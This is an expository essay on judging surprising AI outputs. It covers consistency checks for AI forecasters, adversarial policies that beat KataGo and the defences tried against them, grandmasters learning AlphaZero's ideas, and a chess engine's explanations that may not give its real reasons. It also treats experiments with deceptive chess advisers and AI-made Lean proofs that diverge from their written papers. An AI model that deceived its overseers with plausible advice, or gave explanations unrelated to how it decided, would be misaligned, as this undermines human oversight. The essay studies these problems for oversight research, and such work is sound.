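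The measure uses a market in which each trade moves the price, so contradictions allow a larger profit when the probabilities are near 0% or 100%. Probabilities of 50% and 60% for an event and its opposite allow a profit of about 0.01, while 89% and 1% allow about 0.06, even though both pairs add up to ten points away from 100%.

Paleka and colleagues counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. By that standard, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed the opposite-event check on 58% of pairs drawn from prediction markets and 52% of those from news articles.

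More consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate, but the strength of the correlation depended on the check. One check requires that the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, equal the chance of both. Failures on this check correlated with forecasting error at 0.92 and 0.71 on the two sets of questions. For the opposite-event check, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. The study covered few forecasters, and part of the correlation arises because stronger models are both more consistent and more accurate.

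Newer models do well on simple consistency checks but less well on harder ones. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent scores for most models on two simple checks, one of the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes and one of whether an outcome gets at least as high a probability as anything that implies it. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports a test of 15 models with 365,100 requests for stock-market forecasts. Even models that did well on simpler tasks were less consistent when forecasting events with richer logical connections.

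The most useful result for judging a single answer comes from *Latent Coherence* (2026), which found that large inconsistencies between a model's probabilities were a sign of inaccurate answers within every model tested. Suppose a model estimates that a supplier has a 50% chance of failing, and that a delivery has a 60% chance of being late if the supplier fails and a 20% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of a late delivery should then be 40%, so an estimate of 30% is off by 10 points. Of the seven frontier models tested, two had average gaps of no more than about 2 points, while three were persistently inconsistent. Most of the test questions were synthetic, with exact solutions, so the link between inconsistency and inaccuracy may be weaker for real forecasts.

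### Consistent and still wrong

A check is more useful if a system can't pass it by giving the same answer every time. An engine that called every position a draw would pass all four chess checks. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster could pass several of their checks by always answering 50%. That forecaster would fail the check on A and B, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

Making answers consistent doesn't necessarily make them more accurate. Suppose the right probability of an event is 80%, and a model gives 50% for the event and 60% for its opposite. Subtracting 5 percentage points from each makes them add up to 100%, but moves the event's forecast to 45%, further from the right answer. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy particular consistency checks, the forecasts improved on those checks but didn't reliably improve on other checks or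 become more accurate.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) reports gains in both consistency and accuracy from a method that also uses the reasoning behind the conflicting forecasts. The reasoning probably helps because the numbers alone aren't enough to tell which forecast rests on a mistake.

*Revealed Rationality* (2026) summarises studies reporting that training can also make models more consistent. But Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on the checks may learn to pass them without becoming more accurate, which would make passing weaker evidence of accuracy.

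A system may also make the same mistake in every version of a question, so its answers agree. Researchers found a weakness of this kind in KataGo by training an opponent against it.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a Go program (the attacker) against a fixed copy of KataGo.

The attacker learned by AlphaZero's method, except that it played against KataGo instead of itself, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies during search. The researchers could run that network on any position but didn't use its weights. A beginner would lose every game to the full KataGo and learn little, so the attacker started against early, weaker versions. It moved on to stronger versions and longer searches as it began to win.

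The first attacker beat KataGo, which was playing without search, by getting it to pass too early under computer scoring rules. The team then barred KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the same attacker lost all 1,000 games. A second attacker, trained against the patched version, exposed a more fundamental weakness.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The second attacker draws KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo rates the ring as safe and doesn't defend it until too late to save the stones.

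The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 playouts per move, which makes it far stronger than any human. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it used 10 million playouts per move, which take over an hour on a good home computer. The attacker used 600 playouts per move and was trained with about 14% as much compute as KataGo. It plays Go weakly enough that human amateurs beat it.

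KataGo's win estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often one move before the attacker captured the ring. The attacker's estimates were less confident and changed more gradually, so an observer would have had more warning from them, even though the attacker was the weaker player.

Consistency checks would have given little warning. KataGo by default averages its move probabilities over rotated and reflected copies of the board, but averaging can't remove an error that KataGo makes on every copy. The recommended-move check wouldn't have helped either while the estimate stayed above 99% from one move to the next.

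Kellin Pelrine, an amateur Go player on the research team, learned the attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on an online server. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat almost anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several other strong engines.

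The ring is the kind of recognisable exception that the argument for deference allows.

Wang and colleagues also looked inside the network, comparing two positions that differed by a single stone, which decided whether the ring was complete. A few channels in one layer responded very differently to the two positions. Such a signal might warn of this blind spot, but the researchers knew what to look for only because the attacker had already found the blind spot.

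### Which defences held

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, and lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network, even when that network used only 32 playouts. After further training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the same network using 4,096 playouts, with a slightly different ring.

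In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences, and trained new attackers against each.

| Defence | Defender's playouts per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
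| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

In each of the defence's nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. KataGo learned to win most games against the earlier attackers, but not against the final one. The new attacks still used rings, but varied their size, their position and the stones inside them. People find all these versions about equally easy to defend against.

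The nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 playouts but only 4% when it used 4,096.

KataGo's developer suggested that its convolutional network, which processes the board through small neighbouring areas, might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training an engine with a vision transformer, which can connect distant parts of the board more directly. It reached roughly top human level but lost to the same kind of attack, so convolutional networks can't be the whole explanation. The researchers suspect self-play, because an engine that only plays copies of itself may never have to learn how such rings can be captured.

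They also found an attack that didn't use a ring. It led the December 2023 network to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions prevented it from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games when the network used 512 playouts, but it worked less well against longer searches.

Defending against one fixed attack took fairly little computing, but none of the defences stopped an attacker that could keep learning. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might work, but finding those attacks takes a lot of computing. In the nine-round experiment, it took 18 times as much as the defence.

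### Stones that make no difference

Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, combined a consistency check with a search for failures. They added one or two irrelevant stones to a Go position, usually deep inside territory one side already controlled, and looked for cases where an engine then chose a losing move.

An added stone is less certain to be irrelevant than turning the board. So the researchers required that adding the stone change KataGo's win estimate, at 800 playouts, by no more than 10 points. They then showed 100 examples to three amateur players, who quickly confirmed that the added stones were irrelevant in 90 of them and accepted the other 10 after longer thought and discussion.

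In 68% of 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, the method found at least one altered position where KataGo, using 50 playouts, chose a losing move. A game offered about 600,000 altered positions on average, so the 68% is not an error rate per move.

The amateurs could confirm every bad move that the networks chose without search, but only 70% of the bad moves that engines chose with search. Search tends to remove the obvious mistakes first, so a stronger engine may make fewer errors, but ones that are harder for its judges to recognise.

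Wang and colleagues consider these tests unrealistic because the move history makes it look as if KataGo had chosen one of the pointless stones. Lan and colleagues found that the history matters, since the success rate of one-stone attacks fell from 84% to 58% when they averaged the network's move probabilities over two orderings of the same moves. They also had no way to steer a real game into the altered positions.

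*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes attacks on a model that continues chess games as sequences of moves. The attackers play only legal moves, and one of them picks the move most likely to draw an illegal reply. Anyone who knows the rules of chess can confirm that the reply is illegal.

### Positions that rarely come up

The rings, at least, rarely occur in human games, according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them, though many professionals used KataGo. Someone who only wants to review their own games can reasonably ignore this weakness.

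The objection doesn't apply to all the chess failures, because three of the four checks used positions from master games. In the recommended-move check, 0.03% of positions had a gap over 0.5. If such positions were spread evenly, a player making 40 moves per game would meet one in about 1.2% of games, at least with an engine limited to 400 playouts.

An opponent can also make a rare position common. Suppose a ring arises by chance in one game in 100,000. The weakness then causes KataGo to lose almost no games and can't be seen in its past results. Once an opponent knows how to build the ring, the same version of KataGo may lose nearly every game.

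A changed environment can have a similar effect by accident, because a system may start to meet situations that were rare or absent in training. No one is searching for the weakness, as an opponent would, so the risk depends on whether the new situations happen to expose it.

### Testing one surprising move

A judge who sees a surprising move can check whether the engine's estimate stays the same when the position is mirrored and after the move is played. Suppose these checks fail for 30% of blunders and 0.1% of good moves. If one move in 1,000 is a blunder, a failed check raises the chance of a blunder from 0.1% to about 23%, while a passed check lowers it only to 0.07%. A failure is therefore a good reason to search longer or consult a different engine.

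These rates are illustrative, and the real ones depend on the engine and the check. An engine can also misjudge who is winning and still choose the best move, so even a clear violation doesn't prove the move was bad.

Attacks that expose an AI system's weaknesses help a judge recognize suspicious moves, such as when KataGo ignores a threat to a large ring of stones. If the position resembles no known failure, the attacks provide little evidence about the move, because finding one weakness doesn't show how many remain.

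AlphaGo played a sound move 37 and a mistaken move 79 in its match against Lee Sedol. Comparing its estimated chance of winning before and after each move would probably have flagged neither.

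## Whether people can tell, and whether explanations help

When automatic checks flag no problem, a person still has to decide whether a surprising move is good. Researchers have studied which moves people admire, what experts learn from stronger engines and how well a program can explain its own choices. Few of these studies test whether people can accept good surprising moves and reject bad ones, which is the ability a supervisor most needs.

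### What people call brilliant

Zaidi and Guerzhoy trained a classifier that predicted with 79% accuracy which chess moves Lichess users had marked as brilliant. They compared the brilliant moves with 1,637 that users had marked as good and 1,600 with some other annotation, but left out moves annotated as bad. Because the classifier never had to separate brilliant moves from blunders, its accuracy doesn't show that it, or the users, could tell which surprising moves were correct.

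The labels are the opinions of anonymous annotators, who could see how a game continued and consult an engine before awarding exclamation marks, so some of their admiration may reflect the result. Zaidi and Guerzhoy add that experts might admire different moves than Lichess users do.

The balanced test also makes the classifier look more reliable than it would be if brilliant moves were rare. It recognised 71% of brilliant moves and wrongly picked 15% of the others, so 83% of its picks are right when the two groups are equally large. If only one move in 100 were brilliant, about 5% of its picks would be right.

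A bad move can fit the profile of a brilliant one. If Leela overrates a move, its estimate of that move can start low and rise with longer search, as it does for a typical brilliant move. A designer could also use the classifier to make an engine choose moves that people admire, without making it play better.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether experts can learn to see the point of a superhuman engine's moves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, they looked for ideas in AlphaZero's chess that people didn't already have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

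AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers, its activations. The researchers assumed that an idea such as "restrict the opponent's pieces" corresponds to a direction in those numbers. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with inferior lines that its search had considered. They looked for a vector v that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

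where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations t moves into the chosen line and an inferior one. Among the vectors that satisfy this, they took the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which favours a simple concept that uses few of the numbers. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

They then filtered the candidates by giving examples of each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right moves in such positions, and checking whether it improved on examples it hadn't seen. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. They dropped 27.1% of the remainder because these were no easier to describe in terms of AlphaZero's games than of human games. Fewer than 2% were left, so the results are weak evidence of how teachable AlphaZero's other ideas are.

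Four players took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues give the scores as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
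|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct out of 52 to 24. The difference is a little over two standard errors if every answer counts as an independent trial, but the answers aren't independent because they come from only four people, each tested on a few concepts. The later puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's calculations.

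"Correct" also meant choosing AlphaZero's move, so a player got no credit for a different move of equal value and would have gained a point for learning to imitate an AlphaZero mistake. Some differences between the players' choices and AlphaZero's may come from different aims. Schut and colleagues observe that people often simplify a winning position to save energy and reduce risk, whereas nothing in AlphaZero's training rewarded winning quickly. The study therefore measures how well grandmasters learned to predict AlphaZero's moves, which is useful but not the same as telling its good moves from its bad ones.

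The players' comments are as informative as the scores. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks a knight with its bishop, provokes a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to e3. The grandmaster solving the puzzle had put the bishop on e3 at once. The pawn move weakens Black's king and makes a queen sacrifice work a few moves later, although the detour looks like a waste of time. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster called the detour "clever". The same player solved none of the first four puzzles on this concept and two of the next four.

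This is the easier of the two cases Yudkowsky distinguished, in which a judge overlooks a move but recognises its strength once shown it. Another puzzle came closer to the harder case. AlphaZero advanced a pawn on the side of the board instead of trying to win back material. A grandmaster who had already studied AlphaZero's solutions to four related puzzles considered the move, but rejected it because Black could bring a rook to c5 and stay ahead in material. AlphaZero's calculations included that reply, after which the pawn keeps advancing, the rook ends up badly placed and Black's pawns become weak.

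Schut and colleagues report that players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose a different one. They had found the move but misjudged it. A supervisor with the same knowledge as these players could override a good decision and give a specific, sensible-sounding reason.

### Whether Go professionals have improved

Go has a much larger record of experts learning from engines. Strong programs that anyone can run have been available since 2017, and professionals study with them regularly. Minkyu Shin and colleagues examined more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021 in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023). They scored each move by the formula

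decision quality = 100 − (engine's win estimate after its preferred move − its estimate after the player's move)

If the engine estimates a 55% chance of winning after its own choice and 52% after the player's, the player's move scores 97. Scores rose significantly after superhuman engines appeared. Players also departed earlier from recorded games, and these new moves tended to score better. Minkyu Shin and colleagues concluded that engines had helped people make better decisions by encouraging them to try new ideas.

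*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) found a similar improvement in 749,190 moves played around the public release of a superhuman Go program. The gains were largest early in the game, and players' moves came to match the program's suggestions more often.

In the blog post *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive Go player interprets the same evidence much less favourably. The 2023 study covers only the first 60 moves of each game, although a full game lasts about 240, and earlier work by a related group found no improvement after move 60. The blogger argues that professionals play most of the opening from memory and need to make only five to ten real decisions in those 60 moves. On this view, professionals have memorised the openings the engine recommends but haven't become better at the part of the game where they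 must think for themselves.

Minkyu Shin and colleagues tested whether memorisation explained the improvement. If it did, they reasoned, the gains should disappear once a game left the recorded positions, but the gains persisted. The blogger replies that this test suits chess better than Go. Go players memorise sequences for one corner at a time, and the corners hardly affect each other early on, so a position can be new as a whole while every part of it is familiar. In one of the blogger's own practice games, the full position was new by move 7, but both players were still following memorised local patterns at move 36.

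That objection is a persuasive criticism of the test, but it doesn't prove that memory explains all of the gains. The blogger offers no new analysis and bases the claim about how little professionals think in the opening on personal experience. The evidence from later in the game also has a problem, because the scores could stay flat after move 60 even if players were losing fewer points there. As the blogger points out, a one-point error can lower the chance of winning by 10 to 20 percentage points in a close position but by almost nothing when one side is far ahead. Late positions are more often lopsided.

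Professionals learn from the same engine that scores their moves, so copying it would raise their scores even if they adopted one of its mistaken openings. To show that they judge unfamiliar moves better than they did before 2016, researchers would have to test them on positions where the engine is sometimes wrong and an exact solution or a stronger engine can determine the right answer.

### When the adviser may be lying

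Unlike the engines discussed so far, which try to play well, an adviser may know more than the judge and want the judge to fail. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed training some chess advisers to want the player to win and others to want the player to lose and give deceptive advice. The player wouldn't know which kind was speaking. Chess suits such a test because the advisers can be far stronger than the player, while the worst result of a mistake is a lost game.

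A deceptive adviser who gives 39 good moves and one losing move is much more dangerous than one who always recommends terrible moves, who is easy to catch. If the player later checks ten of those 40 moves at random, there is a 75% chance that all ten will be good. An adviser's record is useful only if the adviser would behave the same way in the decisive position.

*Deception Chess* tried a version of this with human advisers. In the first game, a volunteer played the engine Komodo 12 on Chess.com with advice from three stronger players, one honest and two deceptive. Someone else assigned the roles at random and told the advisers privately, so the volunteer had to work out whose advice to follow. Debate is meant to solve this problem, except that here two of the three debaters were on the same side.

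One deceptive adviser later recalled suggesting a king move that the volunteer and both other advisers immediately thought was terrible. The adviser felt unable to withdraw it, because an honest person who believed in the move wouldn't have changed their mind without seeing a concrete refutation. The lie failed because the move looked bad, and the volunteer might also have rejected a good move that looked equally bad. In a second game, against Komodo 10, the advisers had to explain chess notation to the player, which took time and may have caused confusion unrelated to deception.

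Single games like these can reveal tactics that advisers use, but not how often people detect them. Someone choosing at random among three advisers would pick the honest one a third of the time, and would pick correctly three times in a row about 4% of the time. Estimating a success rate to within ten percentage points would take around 100 games if the true rate were near 50%. The result of a game is also a poor measure of whether the player identified the honest adviser, since the player may lose to Komodo with good advice or beat it despite some bad advice.

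A follow-up, *AI debate*, removes the opponent and asks readers to judge two chess positions, one of which comes with a complete written argument between two imaginary AIs. The organiser aimed it at players rated below about 1900 on Lichess and asked them not to use an engine. Because the argument is already written, it is much easier to collect many verdicts on it. But with only two positions, the results depend heavily on which ones the organiser chose and how well one person wrote both sides of the argument.

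The human advisers in these trials were also much closer in strength to the people they advised than AlphaZero is to a grandmaster. When the gap is small, the weaker player can follow some of the concrete variations and notice when one fails. When it is large, the weaker player may have little to judge the advice by except general principles such as "keep your king safe", which an honest adviser and a liar can both cite.

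### A program that explains its moves

Ordinary chess engines don't explain their moves in words. Language models can, but they have mostly played weaker chess. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, combined the two in a program called QUEEN. One of Leela's networks processes the position, and connecting layers pass its activations to a small language model, which writes an explanation, a recommended move and a line of best play.

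They first trained the connecting layers on questions about where the pieces were and which moves were possible. They then trained QUEEN on explanations by GPT-5.6-Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, set to low reasoning effort. A filter removed any explanation that recommended an illegal move or a mistake, which left 8,602 of the original 15,000. QUEEN then improved over seven rounds. In each round, it analysed the positions after three candidate moves, another language model combined the three analyses into one explanation, and QUEEN trained on the result.

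Bhaskar and colleagues used Stockfish to find false analysis. For each move in an explanation's main line, Stockfish searched a million positions, and the move counted as a mistake if it lowered the expected winning chance by at least ten percentage points. They couldn't check words such as "fork" or "outpost" this way, so they asked GPT-5.6-Sol, now at high effort, to rate each explanation from 1 to 5, given the position and Stockfish's three best lines.

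| Model | Estimated rating | Sound first move | Whole line sound | Correct use of concepts | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 97.1% | 66.6% | 2.76 | 4.45 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 2201 | 89.0% | 63.0% | 3.30 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2071 | 86.8% | 61.5% | 3.61 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 1822 | 73.6% | 47.1% | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1-4B | 514 | 38.8% | not measured | 2.16 | 4.94 |

The percentages are based on 1,000 positions from human games. The ratings are rough because they come from only 32 games per model. C1-4B, a small chess-trained language model, lost all its games.

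A model's fluency was almost useless as a guide to whether it was right, so a reader who trusted the best-written explanation would often have chosen a weaker model. C1-4B wrote nearly as fluently as GPT-5.6-Sol but recommended a mistake or an illegal move in most positions. QUEEN, by far the strongest player, scored lowest for fluency and second lowest for its use of concepts.

One of QUEEN's published explanations recommends a reasonable queen move, but supports it partly by saying that a black knight on f8 is still on its starting square. Any beginner could catch this error, because Black's knights start on b8 and g8. Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that such invented details can survive from one round of training to the next, because the process corrects the moves but not the text explaining them.

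The test of the explanations is weaker than the test of the moves. No people judged the explanations, and GPT-5.6-Sol gave its own explanations the highest score for concepts. They may deserve that score, but the experiment can't rule out that the model is biased towards its own way of describing chess. The test of the moves depends on Stockfish being much stronger than QUEEN, and nobody has an equivalent checker for a surprising move by the strongest system available.

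### Whether the explanation gives the real reason

An explanation may not describe why the system chose a move, even if every statement in it is true. Bhaskar and colleagues worried that QUEEN might simply copy Leela's preferred move and make up an explanation for it, so they tested it on 1,000 positions that each had at least five nearly equal moves. QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 53.8% of them, which shows that it doesn't just copy. But this also means that QUEEN can't be used to explain Leela's choices, since in more than half of such positions it would be justifying a move that Leela didn't prefer.

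The result also does not show that QUEEN's stated reasons produced its choice. There is some reason to doubt that they did, because QUEEN was trained on explanations written to justify moves that had already been chosen. A fixed numerical rule picked the best of the three candidate moves, and a language model then wrote the combined explanation. That language model was instructed to keep the chosen move even if the written analysis made another look better.

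The gap between the stated reasons for a move and how it was chosen is easier to see in a variant of the program. Bhaskar and colleagues generated its first training explanations from a search tree, without using a language model. The search scored positions with Stockfish's neural network, but the explanations described changes in separate handwritten features, such as pawn structure and king safety. An explanation that a move connects two pawns might be correct, even though that feature played no part in the score used to select the move.

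Researchers can look inside a system instead of relying on what it writes. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024), which Bhaskar and colleagues build on, found that Leela's activations contain information about tactical continuations as well as the current position. The network seems to represent later moves in a line before any search begins. A judge who could read off the continuation behind a baffling move would at least know which line to check.

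A network may contain information that it doesn't use, so a stronger test than finding the information is to change the activations and see whether the output changes. Schut and colleagues did this with known strategic themes, using about 100 puzzles for each. When they shifted AlphaZero's activations towards the vector for a theme, its network solved more of the puzzles on that theme. The vectors that represented their themes most accurately helped most. This is good evidence that the vectors influence AlphaZero's moves, but it doesn't show that one concept explains a whole decision, and they note that a plan may combine several.

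The real reason for a decision can also be a bad one. KataGo left its rings of stones undefended because it rated them as safe. A perfect reading of its network would have shown a judge this reason, but to recognize the mistake, the judge would still have needed to know that the rings could be captured.

Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020) argue in *Domain-Level Explainability* that many methods of explaining AI systems assume an expert already understands the problem and can recognise the right action. This assumption fails for a move like AlphaGo's move 37. A common approach approximates a complicated system with a simpler one that people can follow, but the simpler version is unlikely to keep whatever made the original superhuman.

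They would prefer tools that let an expert ask what the system predicts will happen, what it would do in a different situation, and how unfamiliar the current situation is to it. Their paper contains no experiment, but the chess work can partly meet two of these requests. The system's expected line of play shows what should happen next, and a comparison with the expert's own move shows what would happen if that move were played instead. Schut and colleagues likewise suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies.

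### More accurate or only more confident

An explanation can make a judge more willing to accept a move without making the judge better at telling good moves from bad ones. Suppose half the moves in a test are good and half are blunders. Without explanations, judges accept 60% of the good moves and 40% of the blunders, so they are right 60% of the time. With explanations, they accept 90% of the good moves and 70% of the blunders. They now accept 80% of all moves instead of 50%, but are still right only 60% of the time.

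Neither the grandmaster study nor the QUEEN study ran this test. Schut and colleagues measured grandmasters' agreement with AlphaZero, and Bhaskar and colleagues had no human judges. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment by Carro and colleagues, in which people judged scientific claims. They became more accurate after reading a debate between two strong models, but not after hearing one adviser argue for one side. An engine's explanation of its own move is closer to the single adviser's argument than to a debate.

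The more often blunders come with convincing explanations, the less such an explanation should count in a move's favor. The flagged move from the theory section had a 1.6% chance of being a blunder. If the system writes a convincing explanation for 95% of good moves and 90% of blunders, reading one lowers that chance only to about 1.5%, so judges would have little reason to feel much safer.

Explanations are more useful when they contain something the judge can test, such as a specific line. But an error in the line doesn't necessarily mean the move is bad. On ordinary positions, 33.4% of QUEEN's lines contained a mistake, but only 2.9% of its recommended moves were mistakes. So when a line was flawed, the recommended move was still sound about 91% of the time. For GPT-5.6-Sol, the weaker player, the figure was about 66%. A judge who rejected every move with a flawed line would have rejected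 many good moves, most of them from the better player.

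## Surprising results outside games: proofs, research and long computer tasks

AI systems now produce surprising results in mathematics, research papers and long programming tasks. How quickly and confidently people can judge these results depends mainly on what they can check. Mathematics allows stricter explanations than chess does, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. Research papers and long programming tasks allow less strict explanations than mathematics.

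### How a computer certifies a proof

Mathematicians usually leave out proof steps that a trained reader can fill in, but a formal proof includes them all. In Lean, a programming language for writing formal proofs, the author writes the definitions, the theorem and the full argument as code. A small core program then checks mechanically that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions or an earlier result, so it can certify a proof that nobody understands.

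Suppose we want to prove in Lean that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither factor is negative in that range. Lean accepts the proof once the code establishes the factorisation, the sign of each factor and the rule that the product of two non-negative numbers is non-negative. If the code used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, Lean would report an error, because at x = 0 the original expression is 1 and this product is −1.

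Lean lets authors mark a missing step with "sorry" or add axioms of their own, so someone has to check that the finished proof contains neither. Lean's core program could also contain a bug, and a second checker written by other people guards against that. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a proof of a 1979 conjecture about which expressions a computer can evaluate efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that the proof passed three independently written checkers, though nobody had yet documented a full review by mathematicians.

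None of this shows that the formal statement matches what its author meant. In Lean, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0. An author can prove that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b. The proof is valid, but a reader who assumes ordinary subtraction would take it for a proof of something false. People have to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which are usually much shorter than the proof.

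A case from 2026 shows how much work this saves. On 26 October OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. This is the first half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million. The written proof ran to 1,147 pages and the Lean version to about a million lines. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists checked that the Lean code corresponded to the problem and said they were satisfied 15 days after the announcement. They said "we do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. OpenAI chose the physicists, but they published the Lean code, so others can repeat the check.

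### A checked theorem and an unchecked paper

A Lean proof certifies its own argument, which may differ from the one in the accompanying paper. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise the 166-page paper by hand. He allows 800 hours a page, 20 times his figure for an undergraduate textbook. His estimate is a guess, but even if it is ten times too high, few people would have attempted the job.

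*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the paper with the Lean code and finds that they differ. One lemma in the paper bounds the size of a function using four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean result needs five and so proves less. A later bound on the pressure has a different formula and a different argument in Lean.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI replies that its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the theorem is probably correct. The risk is that a mathematician will build on a lemma from the paper, believing that Lean has checked that lemma.

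The mismatch arises because the AI system revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process requires it to follow the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a supposed proof containing the wrong factorisation above, (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The model returned valid code that used the correct factorisation. A user who saw only that Lean had accepted the result could have concluded that the original argument was sound.

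They also argue that translating mathematical texts faithfully is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can solve that problem in every case. This rules out an automatic translator that is right about every possible text, but people can still check a particular statement, as the Yang–Mills committee did. *Unit* (2026) describes a more modest checker that reports which definitions and lemmas a formal proof uses, so that a reader can compare them with a detailed written proof. The arguments may still differ even when the definitions and lemmas match.

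### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 open problems and claimed full solutions for 63% of the families and special cases for another 27%. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the families, so people have to check the other 216 or so by reading them. Four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

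OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) traces the withdrawal to a wrong sign. The error invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction that two others had borrowed from it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases repairing proofs or correcting claims.

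Accounts differ on who found the error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, whereas Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* gives the company's account that it found the error in its own audit. If so, the company could have caught it before publishing.

Three withdrawals out of 722 come to 0.4%, but that figure covers only the errors found in a day, so it doesn't give the overall error rate. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, Infobae reports. He is concerned about the part without Lean proofs. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven of them relevant,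 and only one had a Lean proof. He expects acceptance to take time.

The way the manuscripts are written makes them slower to read. A mathematician at Monash University writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague couldn't understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems and would have rejected it as a journal editor. She also asked an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the best-known results, and its reply described the result as "a serious hallucination". A verdict like that is of little use without a specific false step that someone can check.

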